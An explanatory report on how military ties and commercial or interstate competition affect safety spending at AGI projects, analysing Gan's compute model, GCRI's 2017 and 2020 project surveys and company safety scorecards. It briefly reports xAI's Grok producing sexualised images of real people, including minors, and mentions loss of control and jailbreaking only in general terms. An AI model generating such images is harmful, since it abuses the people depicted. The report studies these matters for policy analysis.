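# How military sponsorship and competition affect safety investment in AGI development

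## AGI projects, safety work, military ties and competition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform most cognitive tasks, whereas narrow AI handles a single job such as playing chess or spotting fraud. An AGI project is any organisation or team working towards such a system, whether or not it uses the term. The best known are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek in China. Lesser-known projects include start-ups and university groups.

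An AGI that fails, escapes its makers' control or helps someone build a weapon could do enormous damage, so many projects spend something on prevention, though they largely decide for themselves how much. Researchers have long worried that competition reduces this spending, because careful work takes time that a rival can use to get ahead. Armed forces fund AGI projects, buy from them and have lately threatened them, and it isn't obvious whether they are more or less careful sponsors than investors.

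### Safety work and what it costs

Safety work is research, testing, monitoring and safeguards meant to stop an AI system from causing serious harm through failure, loss of control or misuse. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists what a responsible developer does, and the list is still a decent guide. Such a developer tests its systems during development, studies their likely effects on society before release, abandons research that fails a high bar of safety, and delays a release until it has established that the system poses no risk to the public. Abandoning research and delaying releases may well be the most expensive of these measures, though they require no laboratory.

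Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that a project gives up for safety work. A lab might pay outside specialists to attack its model before release, or assign good engineers to look for dangerous behaviour instead of improving the model. It might also run safety experiments on chips that could have trained the next model, or hold back a finished model for another month of testing.

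Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites two figures for safety investment. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, and OpenAI pledged in 2023 to put 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then toward safety work.

Gan, an economist, also offers a model that can be used to estimate how much shifting computing power to safety research would delay AI progress. It covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. The model assumes a hypothetical lab that puts 50 percent of its computing power into making models more capable, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. If the lab doubled the safety share to 10 percent and took all of the increase from capability research, it would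 move at √(45/50), or about 95 percent, of its former pace, provided that research speed varies with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's main example. By Gan's equations, the period would then end about 18 days later.

Losing 18 days over 18 months would drop a leading lab to second place if its rival were two weeks behind. The lab could instead use chips that now serve its customers for safety work, which would preserve its lead but reduce its revenue.

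### Rules about use

A use restriction is a rule about what customers may do with a model, such as a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It differs from safety work, though people often call both "safeguards". A lab can drop its ban on a military use without changing how it tests its models, or keep the ban, and the reputation for caution it brings, while halving the testing.

Restrictions on military use sometimes overlap with technical safety work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), defended two restrictions on what the US military may do with the company's models. He opposed mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. Engineering can't answer that objection, since a more reliable model would only be better at surveillance. He opposed fully autonomous weapons mostly because today's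 models are "simply not reliable enough", so enough successful safety work would presumably remove much of that objection. A restriction can also take up engineers' time if the lab trains its model to refuse the forbidden requests rather than only banning them by contract.

### Military ties and two kinds of competition

A military tie is any link between a project and armed forces. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, used a broad rule of this sort and counted a project as connected if it had any identifiable link, however limited, even one that had nothing to do with AGI. That is sensible for a first census. But it puts a professor with a grant for basic research in the same box as a company that helps plan military operations, and the two have very different reasons to be careful or careless. Four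 kinds of tie are worth keeping apart:

- A research grant pays for a particular piece of research, sometimes with no military application in view. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds university groups in this way.
- In a purchase, armed forces pay to use a model. US defence agencies use Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, among other things, by Amodei's account.
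- In joint development, the two sides build or test something together. Amodei offered the Pentagon joint research on making models reliable enough for autonomous weapons; at the time of the statement it had not accepted.
- Coercion is legal or political pressure on a developer. According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, in a dispute that Anthropic was still asking a full appeals court to rehear in October, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reported.

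A grant can pay for safety work directly, if the agency wants to fund it. A purchase brings in revenue that the developer may spend on anything, and it may come with a delivery date. The threats against Anthropic concerned its use restrictions, and nothing in Amodei's account suggests that the Pentagon asked the company to test its models less.

Competition can be commercial or interstate. Companies compete for customers, investors, staff and technical leadership, and countries compete for military or economic advantage from AI. Discussions of interstate competition usually focus on the United States and China, as do the papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

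Competition between companies and competition between states can reinforce each other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that companies face incentives to deploy quickly because of the perception that their country stands to gain. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that states are in an arms race, but grants that the perception of one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing. Decision-makers' beliefs about a race may affect safety investment more than whether the race exists.

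### What could push safety investment up or down

Two labs might each be three months from releasing a similar product, with one of those months set aside for safety testing. If only one lab skips the tests, it finishes a month ahead and takes the larger share of the market. Each lab can see this, so both skip the tests. Neither gains a lead, and both release more dangerous products. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party expects to do better by not cooperating. Askell and colleagues made this argument while working at OpenAI, and OpenAI itself repeated the warning in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019). Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modelled the idea as a formal game. States could face the same problem. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states racing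 to deploy a technology that endangers both.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends on several assumptions. One is that being first brings an advantage. Often it doesn't, because a company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from the leader's mistakes. Another is that safety work slows the lab down more than other uses of the same resources would. AI development may also have no finish line, only a lead that companies keep trying to hold, in which case the pressure to hurry depends on how small the gap is.

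Drug companies gain a lot by reaching the market early, yet they generally don't keep cutting safety to beat their rivals. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and buyers have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. If they are right, competition harms safety mainly where companies don't bear the losses from their accidents.

An externality is a cost of an actor's decision that falls on others, so the actor has too little reason to avoid it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians and other drivers as well as its buyer. The harm from an AI accident could spread much further, and beyond a certain size the developer could not pay for the damage even if a court ordered it to. Because a company can lose only what it has, it has little financial reason to distinguish a disaster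 that would bankrupt it from one a thousand times worse.

Under this hypothesis, even a developer with no competitors would spend too little on preventing harm to strangers. An agreement to slow down or a merger of projects would therefore help if the race is the main problem, but if the externality is the main problem, a monopoly would keep underspending until a law or a liability rule made it pay. Both are probably at work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and aims to measure how much of the incentive to race comes from the shared hazard and how much from the contest itself.

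Customers may instead push companies toward safety, but this depends on whether they can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. If they can, they will pay more for the safe one, and a company that sells the other kind will lose sales and reputation and risk lawsuits. Buyers of AI are no more able to judge its safety than air passengers are to inspect the software that flies the plane, since even developers do not fully understand how their models reach decisions. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is a poor method because the first accident might be a catastrophe.

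One view is that a military sponsor raises safety investment by insisting on reliability and paying for the tests. Armed forces are unusually well-equipped customers, with their own test ranges and safety engineers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* states that "Militaries want their systems to work" and that fear of being unable to validate AI fully is a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. CNA (2019), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, described strict requirements, testing and legal review of weapons as standard practice in the Department of Defense.

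Military demand for reliability supports safety work only up to a point, because a buyer pays for the reliability it needs. An army that wants a dependable planning tool has no special reason to fund research into whether the developer's next, much stronger model will stay under human control. The article on strategic stability is also explicitly about algorithms built for specific tasks, not AGI.

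The contrary hypothesis is that a military sponsor values speed and secrecy above care. The clearest support comes from the same department that CNA praised, now called the US Department of War. In a January memorandum on AI strategy, the department told its leaders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (US Department of War, 2026), where alignment means making an AI system do what people intend. It listed test and evaluation among the areas in which staff must remove "blockers", and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in statute. It also asked for the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases.

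The memorandum is weaker evidence than it looks about what AGI projects spend on safety. Its 30-day deadline starts at public release, so it limits the time for the department's own checks but not for the developer's earlier testing. Any effect on developers would have to be indirect, for instance through lower standards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that this is already happening because AI developers have replaced established safety engineering with looser methods of their own, which speed up military adoption and lower the threshold that a system must pass.

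Secrecy could also do harm because a rival who cannot see how far a classified project has progressed may assume the worst and hurry. This has some theoretical support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain a slower pace.

A military sponsor could behave in both ways at different times. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that states ordinarily have good reason to review AI weapons rigorously before using them, but that they can become less willing to do so.

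### Why cause is hard to show

In a survey of AGI projects, Fitzgerald and colleagues found a cluster of academic projects that pursue knowledge for its own sake, do no visible work on AGI safety and in many cases have funding from military research agencies. This does not show that the funding caused the neglect of safety, because academic projects in general did little about safety in the survey, and military research agencies like to fund basic research, which universities do. Comparing university groups with and without military grants would be a fairer test, but the numbers are small.

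Projects also choose their sponsors. A lab that cares strongly about safety may turn down a defence contract whose terms it dislikes, and the contract then goes to a lab that cares less. Anyone who compared the two afterwards would find the military-funded lab less careful, even if the money had changed neither lab's behaviour. Rivalry raises a related problem, because governments often turn to military AI when they feel threatened by another country's progress. A lab that cuts its testing at such a moment might be responding to the new sponsor, the foreign rival or a commercial competitor.

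Much of the relevant information is also secret. Military research is often classified, and the Department of War's memorandum has a classified annex. Companies rarely publish how they divide their staff and chips. Fitzgerald and colleagues used only open sources and marked a project's military connections "unspecified" when they could not determine them, so the absence of a known tie is weak evidence that a project has none.

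Companies mostly publish statements about safety, which are easier to make than a month's delay. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that a project's real attributes may differ from its published ones, and point out that most of the corporate projects they found did not list profit among their goals. Safety statements deserve the same suspicion, since a company can announce a priority that it never funds or do useful work that it never announces. Even full accounts would not settle how much a company spends on safety because, as Gan notes, safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a lab under pressure to look responsible has a strong incentive to record the whole cost as safety spending.

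## The 2017 and 2020 surveys of AGI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, was the first to record military ties and attention to safety project by project. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) listed 45 AGI projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 with a wider search and listed 72, of which 53 had roughly 15 full-time staff or fewer. Much larger companies have since overtaken most of the field, and neither ChatGPT nor Anthropic existed in 2020. The 2020 data can still be used to check whether projects with military ties neglected safety more than the rest. They did so slightly more, but the difference is probably not meaningful.

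### Expert opinion before the surveys

Before these surveys, writers could rely only on opinions. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported the views of 21 people who attended AGI-09, a research conference in Washington in March 2009. The respondents estimated the probability of a bad outcome for humanity in three scenarios, in which the first AGI to pass the Turing test (converse well enough to be taken for a human) came from an open-source project, the US military or a for-profit company.

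*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a popular write-up of the results, reports that opinions "diverged wildly". Four respondents put the probability above 60 percent whoever built the system. Only four gave the same estimate for all three developers, so most respondents thought the sponsor mattered. But they disagreed about which sponsor was the most dangerous, especially about open-source and military projects.

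Some of this disagreement may have arisen because several respondents worried mainly about the AGI itself and others about the humans who would control it. An army looks like a poor choice to someone who fears misuse, but someone who fears an accident might well prefer a disciplined organisation that keeps its code secret to a project that releases its code to everybody.

The respondents also had little faith in big budgets. Asked to imagine $100 billion a year for AGI research (or $1 billion on some copies, because of a typo), they moved their forecasts by only a few years, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Several thought the money would slow progress by turning scholars into fundraisers and administrators. Several recommended modest grants to many groups instead of a Manhattan Project. US military agencies funded AGI research in roughly that way over the next decade, judging by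 GCRI's surveys.

That scepticism now looks mistaken, since much of AI's recent progress has come from enormous spending on chips. AI Impacts also warns that people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive. Answers from 21 respondents, six of them PhD students, cannot establish whether a military sponsor is more dangerous than a commercial one, but they do show that people in the field had no shared view on the question.

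### How GCRI found and coded the projects

Baum searched journals and conference proceedings on AGI, earlier technical surveys and the web. Fitzgerald and colleagues added GitHub, where programmers share code; Crunchbase, a database of start-ups; and suggestions from readers. These new sources supplied 26 of the 39 projects that had not appeared in the 2017 list. Many of the 39 had already existed in 2017, and the revised total for that year was 70, so Baum had missed more than a third of the projects. Nearly all of those he missed were tiny.

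A project counted as active if it had shown some public activity in the past three years, such as a paper or a website update. Groups that worked on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, counted only if they said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to include them all. OpenAI and DeepMind were included, but Google Brain was not, because it seemed to focus on narrow AI. Google has since merged it with DeepMind.

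Fitzgerald and colleagues gave each project one of three codes for military ties. "Yes" meant that the project was inside a military organisation, took military money or otherwise worked with armed forces. "No" meant that the project had stated that it did not collaborate with militaries, and everything else was "unspecified". They looked for ties on project websites, on the wider web and in the acknowledgements of recent papers. They found nine projects with ties and two without, and could not determine whether the other 61 had any. The two without ties were AERA, an Icelandic project whose leader has criticised military AI, and the Human Brain Project, a European consortium whose EU funding allows only civil purposes.

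These figures mean that the true number of military-linked projects in 2020 could be from nine to 70. Fitzgerald and colleagues think many of the 61 unspecified projects probably had no ties, which is easier to believe of a hobbyist on GitHub than of a large company. The survey listed DeepMind as "unspecified" even though its parent company, Google, had extensive contracts with US defence agencies, because those contracts appeared to be unrelated to DeepMind. It listed the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence (RCBII) in Beijing as a "yes" because its researchers had written a paper with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences. For a study of sponsorship this is the wrong way round, since DeepMind depended on Google far more than a research institute depends on its co-authors.

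The safety codes were as follows, with the 2017 column covering all 70 projects in the revised list.

| Safety code | Meaning | Projects in 2017 | Projects in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Makes dedicated efforts on AGI safety | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | Acknowledges safety issues but makes no dedicated effort | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | Argues that concerns about AGI safety are wrong or misguided | 4 | 4 |
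| Unspecified | Public sources do not settle the matter | 39 | 38 |

When a project fitted more than one code, Fitzgerald and colleagues chose the one that indicated the most engagement with safety. They coded Susaro, a small company, as active because its website promised to build systems with "an unprecedented degree of safety", even though its founder had written that AGI doomsday scenarios were logically incoherent.

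These codes don't measure safety investment. Fairy Tale Artificial General Intelligence Solutions, a tiny Irish project, received the code "active" because its GitHub page repeatedly mentioned safe AGI. DeepMind, which was running long-term safety research with OpenAI, received the same code.

### Companies and universities

If active and moderate projects both count as engaged with safety, 30 of the 72 projects (42 percent) were engaged. Fitzgerald and colleagues write that academic projects in particular had done little about safety, but their counts only weakly support this. Of the 42 projects based purely at companies, 19 were engaged (45 percent), compared with 5 of the 13 based purely at universities (38 percent). If a paper on AGI safety by one more professor had made a sixth university project count as engaged, the university share would have been 46 percent, higher than the companies'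 share.

The comparison reverses if only projects coded as active on safety are counted. The survey's appendix shows 9 such projects among the 42 corporate ones (21 percent) and 4 among the 13 academic ones (31 percent). Companies were more often coded as moderate, which required very little. AGi3, a Californian start-up, received that code because its founder had said in an interview that AGI involved "risks and dangers".

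The companies compare better when project size is taken into account. Of the four projects with about 50 full-time staff or more, OpenAI and DeepMind were active on safety, while Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, two academic efforts in Lausanne to simulate brains, showed no identifiable engagement with it. The survey does not include a headcount of people working on AGI safety in 2020, but one would very likely have favoured the companies.

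Engagement with safety seems to have varied more clearly with a project's purpose. Of the 20 projects whose only stated goal was to benefit humanity, 11 were engaged with safety, compared with 4 of the 11 whose only stated goal was to advance knowledge. One possible reason is that researchers who want to understand the mind may not think of the resulting program as something that could hurt anyone. The difference could also reflect public relations, since a company that writes about helping humanity on its website will probably mention safety there too.

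### The nine projects with military ties

Most of the military-linked projects were building cognitive architectures, which are computer models of a mind's overall structure. The appendix gives the following details.

| Project | Lead institution | Military tie | Safety code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | Carnegie Mellon University | US Navy research funding; US military collaborators | Unspecified |
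| China Brain Project | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Partnership with the Academy of Military Medical Sciences | Unspecified |
| CLARION | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | US Navy and Army research funding | Unspecified |
| Cyc | Cycorp, a company in Texas | $25 million contract to analyse terrorism for the US military | Active |
| Leabra | University of California, Davis | US Navy and Army research funding | Active |
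| LIDA | University of Memphis | Earlier system for the US Navy, with Navy funding | Active |
| RCBII | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Paper with the Academy of Military Medical Sciences | Unspecified |
| Sigma | University of Southern California | US Army, Navy and Air Force research funding | Unspecified |
| Soar | University of Michigan and its spin-off SoarTech | US military research laboratories as customers | Unspecified |

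Three of the nine projects were engaged with safety, or 33 percent, against 42 percent of all 72 projects. At the overall rate, the expected number would be 3.75, so the shortfall is less than one project. A random sample of nine of the 72 projects would include three or fewer engaged ones about 43 percent of the time.

A sample of nine could have revealed only a very large effect. Even if just one of the nine had been engaged with safety, a random draw would produce a result that low about 5 percent of the time. Military money and attention to AGI safety can go together, since LIDA and Leabra had both, but nine cases can't show whether the money made researchers somewhat more or less careful.

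Academic culture could explain the small gap. Of the nine projects with a known military tie, five were purely academic, and two of those five were engaged (40 percent). Of the eight purely academic projects without a known military tie, three were engaged (38 percent). The gap nearly disappears among academic projects, though with only 13 of them, chance could easily have produced a difference in either direction.

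That leaves Cyc, which was engaged, and Soar and the two Chinese institutes, which were not. The "unspecified" codes for the Chinese institutes deserve little weight because Fitzgerald and colleagues searched mainly in English and may well have missed a safety statement in Chinese. They also could not find a website for the China Brain Project, so they were unlikely to find much about its position on safety.

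The evidence for the three positive codes also varies in strength. LIDA's is the strongest, since the project has a paper on the difficulty of defining human ethics precisely enough to program and has also worked with ethicists on moral decisions by AGI. Leabra's code is based on a 2017 paper with "some initial ideas" for making brain-like AGI safer. The survey's appendix cites that paper as grounds for coding Leabra as moderate, but its entry for Leabra lists the project as active. Both codes count as engaged, so the total is still three.

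Cyc is the doubtful case because its classification depends on a remark from Lucid AI, a company trying to commercialise the software, that human experts can easily review the system's chains of reasoning. This is useful for safety, but any intelligence analyst would also want it from a program that names suspected terrorists, and nothing in the entry suggests that Cycorp built the feature with AGI in mind. Without Cyc, the proportion drops to two in nine.

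LIDA's tie to the Navy came through IDA, an earlier system that the Navy used to distribute jobs and that the survey describes as a past project. The safety papers date from 2010 and 2015. The table therefore lists a military tie and a safety code without showing that they overlapped in time, let alone that one influenced the other. A proper test would follow the same research group before and after it took military money, and neither survey did that.

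In the 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues also write that ten projects had military ties in 2017, but they name only nine: ACT-R, CLARION, DSO-CA, Icarus, Leabra, LIDA, Sigma, SNePS and Soar. The tenth is almost certainly Cyc, because the 2020 list includes it without marking its tie as new. By their account, three of the 2017 projects later went inactive and two other projects gained ties, which brings the total from ten to nine.

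The fall from ten to nine projects with military ties is weak evidence of a military retreat from AGI. Icarus went quiet and its leader took a post in New Zealand. SNePS stopped when its leaders retired, and DSO-CA, at Singapore's defence research agency, stopped when its leader left. Two other projects, both Chinese, gained military ties.

### Whether armed forces set the goals

Fitzgerald and colleagues found no public sign that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. Most of the projects' military ties were grants for basic research. Cyc and Soar were the main exceptions, and their military applications were largely tactical, meaning they slightly improved existing capabilities without changing how wars are fought.

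Eight of the nine military-linked projects said they wanted to advance knowledge. The exception was Cyc, the only one based purely at a company, which stated humanitarian goals. Fitzgerald and colleagues conclude that the projects and their host institutions, not the armed forces, set the goals. This fits the wider data, because six of the nine academic projects without known military ties also said they wanted to advance knowledge.

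The conclusion is probably right about instructions, since the Office of Naval Research had no need to tell a professor of cognitive science what to study. But a sponsor can also influence research by choosing whom to fund. A military agency that wants basic research on the mind will pick professors who already want to do it, so their goals will look entirely their own. The same could be true of safety. If an agency never asked about AGI safety in its grant applications, some of the groups it funded would happen to care about safety and most wouldn't, which is the pattern in the nine cases.

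Stated goals are also a poor guide to what a project does for its customers. Cyc was coded as humanitarian because of a line on its website about AI making humans better, and its parent company had a contract to analyse terrorism for the US military. The two are compatible, but no reader could have inferred the contract from the website's statement of purpose.

### Competition in the surveys

The surveys also contain some evidence on commercial competition. Between 2017 and 2020, the number of projects at private companies rose from 32 to 39, and the number at universities fell from 21 to 15. Engagement with safety rose slightly over the same period, from 27 of 70 projects to 30 of 72, although one might expect it to have fallen if companies under competitive pressure neglect safety.

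This is weak reassurance because the surveys coded what projects said about safety, which is probably the last thing to get worse when deadlines are tight. A lab that halved its safety team to keep up with a rival would still have been coded "active", and a start-up that added a paragraph about responsible AI to its website could have moved up to "moderate".

Fitzgerald and colleagues were fairly optimistic about races in general. They thought the community was at least partly cooperating, because projects had many links to each other, such as shared staff and the safety research that OpenAI and DeepMind did together. They also thought relations between countries looked more cooperative than competitive, since the United States was involved in six of the nine projects that China led or joined. However, the projects new to the 2020 list had fewer links to others, and most kept their code private,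 as one would expect of companies selling products.

### After 2020

The 2020 table does not include the military ties that matter most today. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts for advanced AI to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, but to none of the nine projects listed as military-linked. Anthropic and xAI did not exist when Fitzgerald and colleagues did their searches, and OpenAI and Google's DeepMind were among the 61 projects whose military ties were unspecified.

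Military funding has shifted from research grants to large commercial contracts, and the recipients have changed too. Even a much larger sample of projects like ACT-R and CLARION would therefore provide little evidence about how a Pentagon contract affects testing at OpenAI.

GCRI does not seem to have repeated the survey since 2020. Company safety scorecards now provide some of the same information, but they cover only a few large developers, whereas GCRI tried to count every project, including those of individual programmers with a GitHub page. Researchers conducting a new survey would have to decide how to handle deep learning, which GCRI left out in 2020 because there was too much of it to survey.

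## Company safety scorecards and disclosures

Raters now publish scorecards of large AI companies, and one does so twice a year. The scorecards are far more detailed than GCRI's 2020 codes, but they mostly cover what companies promise and publish, with very little on what they spend. Anyone who wants to know whether a military contract or a rival's launch changed a lab's safety investment has to infer it from figures that companies released for other reasons.

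### The AI Safety Index

The broadest of these scorecards is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The fourth edition, published in July, graded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The index exists partly to counter competitive pressure, which the institute argues may reward profits over safety. The institute hopes that public grades will damage the reputations of careless companies.

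The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3. They used company documents, research papers, press reports and benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and xAI failed to reply for the first time since the first edition.

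The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities, including tests by outsiders. The safety frameworks domain covers policies that link such abilities to safeguards, and the existential safety domain covers plans and research for controlling much stronger AI.

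Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

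| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F | Yes |
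| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

The gap between the top three and the bottom three is too wide to be an accident of grading, but small changes between editions could be. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 required for a C+. Even if all seven experts had graded OpenAI in all six domains, raising three or four of those 42 grades by one step would have restored the C+. The institute lists OpenAI's grade as a C in the tables but as a C+ in one paragraph of the results.

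Since the winter edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), which covered eight companies, the Future of Life Institute has also added a panel member and two indicators to the current harms domain, one on safety incidents and one on military use. xAI received an F in that domain after its chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including minors, on a large scale. Part of xAI's overall fall from D to F may therefore come from an indicator added since December.

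The evidence sheet that the experts received contains at least one apparent mistake. It credits Alibaba Cloud with emergency drills and a round-the-clock duty roster, citing the company survey, but Alibaba did not answer that survey. The wording matches the reply from Z.ai, whose final score differed from Alibaba's by 0.01 points.

Some of the 37 indicators have little to do with safety work. A company could satisfy two of them, without assigning any engineers to safety, by answering the institute's survey and endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

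Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promises to pause development. Those four companies still ranked highest of the nine graded. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's framework earned the best grade. It is reasonable to grade a detailed policy with a weakened promise above no policy, but this means a company can earn a high grade even after substantially weakening its commitments.

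### What the companies dispute

In their survey replies, OpenAI and Meta each said they had published a plan for keeping AGI controllable, and supplied links. In its evidence sheet, however, the institute reported finding no explicit strategy at OpenAI and no existential safety strategy at Meta.

They disagree about what counts as a plan. The institute wants companies to have detailed research agendas that are "highly likely to solve" the central problems of controlling AGI. Probably no company has such an agenda, however much it spends. The low grades in existential safety may therefore reflect the state of the science as much as the companies' effort.

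The institute and developers also disagree about the independence of outside testers. The institute considers testers less independent when the developer compensates them, and names Google DeepMind and OpenAI as developers that do. Google DeepMind replied that it pays testers to compensate them fairly for their time, and that payment never depends on their conclusions. OpenAI replied that it gives testers free credits for using its models, and that neither it nor the testers regard these as a financial incentive. The institute responded by asking separately about financial, governance and commercial ties, so that it can record all outside testing and judge its independence as a separate matter.

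The hardest objection to answer is that the grades penalize companies for not disclosing their practices. Z.ai told the institute that it has an internal plan for controlling AGI but has not published it because the field is changing quickly and much is uncertain. Chinese companies also make fewer voluntary commitments, perhaps partly because their regulators expect other things of them. The institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese rules to help them account for this. It concedes that it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice and must assume that companies' official reports are true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) sensibly warned readers not to treat the scores as certificates of how safely a model performs.

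### Other ratings

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell to 40 out of 100. IBM scored highest, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest. Stanford University announced the result under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, but the raters had also added indicators and made several existing ones stricter (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), so a company that disclosed as much as before could have lost points.

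Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, wrote transparency reports for the raters, who had to write the reports for the other six themselves. Anthropic was one of those six, although it has the best grade for information sharing in the AI Safety Index. The two assessments cover different information, and a company can be open about its safety policies without helping outsiders document how it builds its models.

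SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies only on their written policies for managing risk. Its July 2025 ratings, since updated, used 65 criteria. A policy scored 0 percent on any criterion it did not mention and 100 percent for exemplary measures, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic led with 35 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, Meta with 22, Google DeepMind with 20 and xAI with 18.

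SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the ratings were independent. The institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and draws on SaferAI's evidence, though its own experts do the grading. If a company's written policy is better than its actual practice, both raters will probably overrate the company.

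### What companies must publish

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish transparency reports on their models.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They test each model, justify their decision to go ahead with it, and report all this to the EU's AI Office. They also keep records for ten years in case the office asks for them. Much of this information may never reach the public.

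According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, none of these duties requires a company to publish its safety budget, the size of its safety team or the computing power it uses for safety. A company could halve its safety team and still comply if it did the work in its framework. Illinois has gone further in one respect by requiring independent audits, which could at least reveal when a company has claimed to do work it has not done.

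The laws also make it harder to infer a company's motives from its documents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. A better framework in 2026 may result more from the laws than from a change in the company's priorities, and the company could publish it in the same month that it cuts staff.

### Budgets, staff, computing power, papers and testing time

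The clearest dollar figures are for money that companies give away. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. In March, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, promised to invest at least $1 billion within 12 months. That sum is hard to interpret because the programme covers both curing diseases and "AI resilience", and the Foundation promised no minimum for either. A company can also increase its gifts to outside researchers while cutting its own safety team's budget.

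Company accounts are unlikely to show how much is spent on safety, because US accounting rules require companies to report a total for research and development but not a separate figure for safety. Even if a company volunteered that figure, it would be hard to check because safety and capability research overlap.

The institute asked each company roughly how many full-time technical employees worked on its safety teams, and only Z.ai gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI instead listed eight teams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta also named teams.

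Z.ai deserves some credit for answering the survey, but its answer of "10+" shows how little a headcount reveals. The figure has no upper limit. The team works on the safety of current products, for example by stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, and Z.ai did not mention any research on controlling future systems in its reply. Another company might give the same work to its product engineers and report a smaller safety team, or move those engineers under a safety manager and report a larger one.

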